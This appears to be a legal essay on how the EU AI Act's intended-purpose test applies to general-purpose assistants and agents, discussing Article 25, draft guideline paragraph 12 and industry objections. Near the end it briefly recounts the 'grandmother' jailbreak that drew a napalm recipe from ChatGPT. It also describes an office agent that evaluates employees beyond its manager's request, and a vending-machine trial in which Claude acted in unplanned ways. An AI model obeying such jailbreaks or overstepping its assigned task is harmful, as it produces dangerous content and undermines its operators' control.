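The employer could hardly meet these duties alone, because it does not know how the developers trained and tested the program. Article 25(2), which the European Union rewrote in the Omnibus, requires the original provider to help with documentation, information about known failures and technical access. But this duty does not apply if the provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. The software company can therefore use one well-drafted clause both to keep its assistant out of the high-risk category and to avoid helping a customer that ignores it. Without that help, the employer probably could not complete the conformity assessment, and so could not lawfully rank applicants with the program.

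### Does mere use change the purpose?

The position is less clear if the employer does not adapt the program. Suppose a recruiter pastes forty CVs into the writing assistant and asks it for a ranking. Article 3(12) ties the intended purpose to the provider's documents, and the recruiter has not changed them. On a literal reading, this is misuse and the intended purpose stays the same. The assistant is then not high-risk, and neither the software company nor the employer has any duties under the high-risk rules, even though the applicants face the same kind of ranking as before. Data protection and discrimination law would still protect the applicants.

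There are good reasons to doubt the literal reading. The European Commission's draft includes deployers among those who can become providers under Article 25(1), but deployers rarely write manuals or advertisements for the software they use. If a system's purpose could change only through such documents, Article 25(1)(c) would hardly ever apply to deployers. Article 25(1) also covers substantial modifications to high-risk systems separately, which suggests that someone can change a system's purpose without changing its code.

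But if every unintended use changed a system's intended purpose, one careless recruiter could make their employer the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would then have to complete a conformity assessment for software it never meant to use that way.

A sensible test would be whether the employer has adopted the new use as its own. If it instructs recruiters to rank applicants with the assistant, or gives them a saved prompt containing its hiring criteria, it has specified a new purpose much as a provider would. A single request that a recruiter makes against company policy would not meet this test. Article 25(1)(c) does not contain the test, and a court could adopt a different one. When the European Commission published its draft in May 2026, it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 to explain in more detail when someone else becomes the provider.

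## Does intended purpose work for general-purpose AI?

The writing assistant in that example was advertised for one use, but customers use ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for almost anything that involves text. The AI Act calls such a product a general-purpose AI system. It runs on a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products.

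### A tool for everything

Boine and Rolnick (2023) write in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* that the European Commission drafted its 2021 proposal with narrow statistical software in mind, such as programs that score a defendant's risk of reoffending. They argue that a general system has no intended purpose to classify. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model not built for any particular task, ten months before the proposal. A later model, GPT-4, could play chess, though badly, without deliberate training for it.

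The weaker of this argument's two claims is that general-purpose AI has no intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by the use the provider describes to customers and in its documentation, rather than by what the developers trained the model to do. A company that advertises help with any task has described a very broad use.

The claim about compliance is more serious. Boine and Rolnick compare AI with geotextiles, fabrics that builders use to drain or reinforce the ground. Separate European standards cover geotextiles for roads and for dams, and a manufacturer can adapt its product to either. A chatbot's provider has a harder task, because many high-risk requirements apply during design and depend on the use. For example, the training data must suit the people the system will assess, and the system must be accurate enough for its purpose. No provider can do this for every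 possible use. Its customers are often in a worse position. Boine and Rolnick expected many of them to be local public bodies that could neither inspect the training data nor afford to adapt the model, and thought some would not comply.

A provider does not have to comply for every use. Annex III is a finite list, so the provider could choose recruitment, test its assistant on CVs, document the results and exclude the other listed uses. This would be expensive, but it is an ordinary business decision.

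### Uses that the provider disclaims

A provider can also disclaim a use for which its product works well. In *Doctor Chatbot*, Hauglid and Mahler (2023) examined chatbots that imitate a therapist's conversations with people who have conditions such as depression or anxiety. Such a chatbot might misread someone's mental state and make it worse, or fail to notice that a user is suicidal. It is a medical device if its provider intends it to treat a condition, so, they observed, providers of consumer chatbots often claim that their products are only for information or wellness. People may also use ChatGPT as a therapist, but Hauglid and Mahler considered it to be outside the medical device definition because it serves a general purpose.

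The same problem arises with the uses listed in Annex III. Boine and Rolnick describe an experiment in which researchers used a large language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending. Annex III covers some systems for assessing the risk of reoffending, but a provider could truthfully say it never intended its model for criminal justice.

A therapy chatbot might not be high-risk even if its provider states its purpose honestly, because it could fall into the lowest class of medical device. The main rule for putting software in a higher class covers programs that inform treatment decisions or monitor physiological processes. Hauglid and Mahler thought that a therapy chatbot did neither, since it delivers the treatment itself. Another rule covers certain devices that treat patients, but it refers to biological functions, which doesn't fit talking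 therapy well. Yet official guidance from 2019 seemed to put some cognitive therapy software in the highest class. Any gap here comes from how medical devices are classified, so legislators could close it without abandoning intended purpose.

### Risks outside the list

Some harms have little to do with any listed use. Boine and Rolnick mention that ChatGPT falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement, and that researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model to propose 40,000 possible chemical weapons. The provider's intended purpose would not deter someone who wanted to use such a model to find a poison.

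The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI, and legislators changed their minds several times about adding some. In November 2021 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, drafted a text under which general-purpose systems had no intended purpose, so selling one would not trigger any duties. In May 2022 it instead proposed that providers meet most of the high-risk requirements if their systems might be used in high-risk contexts, unless they had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in the accompanying information. Boine and Rolnick thought providers could simply have written such an exclusion into their terms. The Council's final version, in late 2022, left the details to a later act.

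OpenAI released ChatGPT at about the same time, and in June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the underlying models. The final Act has a chapter on these models. Parts of the industry opposed broad coverage. Some companies had lobbied for a narrower definition of AI, and BSA (2025), an association of business software companies, later warned the Commission against treating all multi-use AI as inherently high-risk.

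Article 53 generally requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Their providers must test them (including by simulating attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

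These duties have applied since August 2025, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that enforcement began a year later. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. One of its commitments, discussed in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), requires a provider to decide who within the company oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The requirement is the same whether customers use the model to write poems or to rank job applicants.

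According to the European Parliament's research service, the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. This arguably departs from risk-based regulation, since the provider of a powerful model has the heavier duties even if all its customers use the model harmlessly. The departure seems justified for dangers such as chemical weapons, because rules based on intended purpose do nothing to stop a malicious user, and the provider can test the model before anyone gets hurt.

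However, this method relies heavily on providers' own judgement. Boine and Rolnick warned that, under the Parliament's version, companies reporting higher risks would reach the market later than those reporting lower ones, which rewards optimistic risk assessments. The model duties also give an individual job applicant little protection. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 specifically requires a provider to check that its model ranks applicants fairly, so Annex III still has to cover chatbots.

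### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The European Commission addressed this problem in paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines. If a provider presents a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions", and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose "will be deemed to also ...", which makes the system high-risk. According to the draft, this applies "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

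A provider cannot exclude high-risk uses just by saying so if its examples or general presentation promote them. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all its materials, including contracts, terms of service and usage policies.

DLA Piper (2026), in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems*, calls this effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks it may set a high bar. Smith (2026), in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, notes that it changes what some people had assumed about general-purpose assistants.

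Suppose a company sells a general assistant for office work. Its terms of service forbid customers to use it for hiring decisions, but a video on its website shows a manager uploading thirty CVs and receiving a shortlist. Under paragraph 12, the assistant is high-risk despite the ban. This result is easy to defend because Article 3(12) already counts sales material as evidence of the intended purpose. It could affect real products, since DLA Piper observes that many providers mention recruitment and other human resources work in their marketing.

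The company then deletes the video. Its advertisements now promise help with "any task at work", and the ban on hiring decisions remains in the terms. Nothing specifically contradicts the ban, but the advertisements do not mention it. Requiring every poster to list the forbidden uses would be excessive. A sensible reading is that the manual and the product page should repeat the ban and that no advertisement should undermine it, but the draft does not settle this. BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) reasonably asks for examples of contractual limits that would be sufficient.

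The ban is also limited to hiring. To keep the assistant out of the high-risk category, the company would have to exclude the other uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring and deciding university admissions.

If the company removes the ban and says nothing about hiring, the assistant is high-risk again, even though nobody has advertised it for recruitment. This is the most disputable part of paragraph 12, because here the company's silence leads to the stricter classification.

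### General software and the opposite default

Recital 6 of Directive 2007/47 left general-purpose software outside the medical device rules even when hospitals used it. A general chatbot whose provider never mentions medicine is therefore not a medical device, and Article 6(1) does not make it high-risk as one. But if the provider never mentions recruitment either, paragraph 12 makes the chatbot high-risk under Annex III.

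There are practical reasons for the difference. Someone has to add formulas to a spreadsheet before it can help with a diagnosis, and buyers of ActiveTwo would have needed extra software, but an assistant can rank applicants as soon as a recruiter asks. The provider can also easily clarify its position by writing an exclusion, whereas a rejected applicant may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

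The legal basis is weaker. Article 3(12) contains no default for providers that say nothing. The Council's May 2022 text came close to one, but the final Act has no such rule, and a court could infer that legislators decided against it. Article 25(1)(c) also refers to general-purpose AI systems that are not classified as high-risk. Paragraph 12 is compatible with this wording, because a system with consistent exclusions would still not be high-risk. But it would be odd if an ordinary chatbot, sold only as a chatbot, were classified as high-risk.

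### Foreseeable use

The draft's reference to foreseeability also causes difficulty because foreseeability cannot distinguish intended purpose from misuse. Paragraph 12 treats the foreseeability of a use as a reason to place it inside the intended purpose, but Article 3(13) treats foreseeable use outside that purpose as misuse.

One way to avoid the circle is to read the broad presentation as establishing the purpose and foreseeability as then limiting it. A provider that advertises its chatbot "for everything" would then not count as intending it to manage a power grid if the chatbot cannot do that. This reading makes sense, but the draft does not quite support it, because "in particular" introduces an example, not a condition.

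BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) asked the Commission to remove the language on feasible and foreseeable uses. This probably would not achieve what BSA wants, because the preceding sentence in the draft guidelines, which does not mention the system's capabilities, would still make a broadly presented system high-risk unless its provider excluded high-risk uses. Replacing "in particular" with "only" would help providers more.

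### Does paragraph 12 test capability?

When the consultation closed, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups feared the draft would classify too many systems as high-risk. BSA makes this argument most fully in its September paper. It contends that paragraph 12 "converts the Act's intended-purpose test into a capability test" because a provider would have to prevent every foreseeable high-risk use, and that this is technically impossible for a general system.

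Dantas reports in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* that the large model providers have made a similar argument. Dantas represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and has about 180 members, including OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The forum spent the afternoon of its first meeting on the draft guidelines.

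Dantas calls the industry's argument a strawman, since a capable system is high-risk under paragraph 12 only if its provider presents it as suitable for anything and does not genuinely limit it. This is the better reading because the draft asks providers to describe limits consistently but does not require them to make high-risk uses impossible.

Dantas then goes further than the draft. Providers already train their chatbots to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, so in Dantas's view they can block high-risk uses too. The comparison is not very persuasive, because a request to compare forty texts with a list of criteria may come from a recruiter or from the judge of an essay competition, and the chatbot cannot always tell which. Such training is also imperfect. Boine and Rolnick describe a user who obtained a recipe for napalm by telling ChatGPT about a late grandmother who used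 to recite it at bedtime. Providers can make some uses harder, but BSA's criticism would be fair if a rule required them to prevent such uses completely.

### Who should be responsible instead?

In its July response, BSA proposed that a system should not be high-risk if its provider clearly presents it as general and not specifically designed for high-risk uses. A customer that used it for a high-risk purpose would change its intended purpose under Article 25(1)(c) and become responsible for it. DLA Piper similarly writes that the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose, but this is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention.

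BSA has a point about control, since a provider may not know what its customers do with a chatbot. But under its proposal, a careless recruiter could again make an employer the provider with a single request. The proposal would also let a company advertise its assistant for every kind of office work, earn money from recruiters and leave the conformity assessment to them.

The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-society group, was more concerned about systems escaping the rules. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the group said that general-purpose models may become high-risk in use even if the original provider did not intend it. It asked the Commission to specify when a deployer that changes a system's purpose takes over the provider's responsibilities. It also criticised examples suggesting that human oversight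 can take a system out of the high-risk category, because people tend to rely too much on machine recommendations.

### AI agents

AI agents make intended purpose harder to apply because they can choose their own steps towards a goal with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act tacitly assumes that one can define a system's limits when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that people have clearly separate responsibilities. The paper also points out that agents are not necessarily high-risk.

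The paper's opening example is a trial in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock. Despite its narrow assignment, it also did things nobody had planned, such as selling metal cubes below cost and offering to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

Such departures matter more when the agent deals with employees. Suppose a manager tells a general office agent to reduce next month's overtime costs. The agent reads the staff's records, evaluates each person's performance and reassigns shifts based on the results. Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate workers and to do some kinds of task allocation, but the manager asked only for lower costs. It is hard to argue that the manager gave the agent a new purpose, so BSA's proposal to hold the customer responsible is least convincing here.

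Paragraph 12 works better in this case because it takes into account how broadly the provider presented the agent before anyone used it. A provider that sells an agent for all office work, without excluding the evaluation of employees, has little ground to object if the agent is used for that purpose.

The draft is more questionable when several companies contribute to one product. BSA objects to paragraphs 75 and 90, under which a component that performs only a narrow procedural task loses its exemption once it is part of a larger high-risk system. This is reasonable if one company splits its own recruitment software into harmless-looking parts, but much less so if a company sells a tool for extracting dates from documents and another company later connects it to an agent that ranks applicants. BSA argues that Article 25 already holds the company that uses the tool this way responsible,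 and that the tool's developer should not be held responsible.

A written exclusion also protects people less when an agent chooses the steps. The terms of service may forbid evaluating employees, but the manager who asked for lower overtime costs did not knowingly break them. The provider would have to build the exclusion into the agent to make it effective, for example by having the agent stop and ask before it assesses anyone's performance. Dantas's case for technical limits is stronger for agents than for chatbots, though paragraph 12 as drafted requires only that the provider describe its limits clearly.
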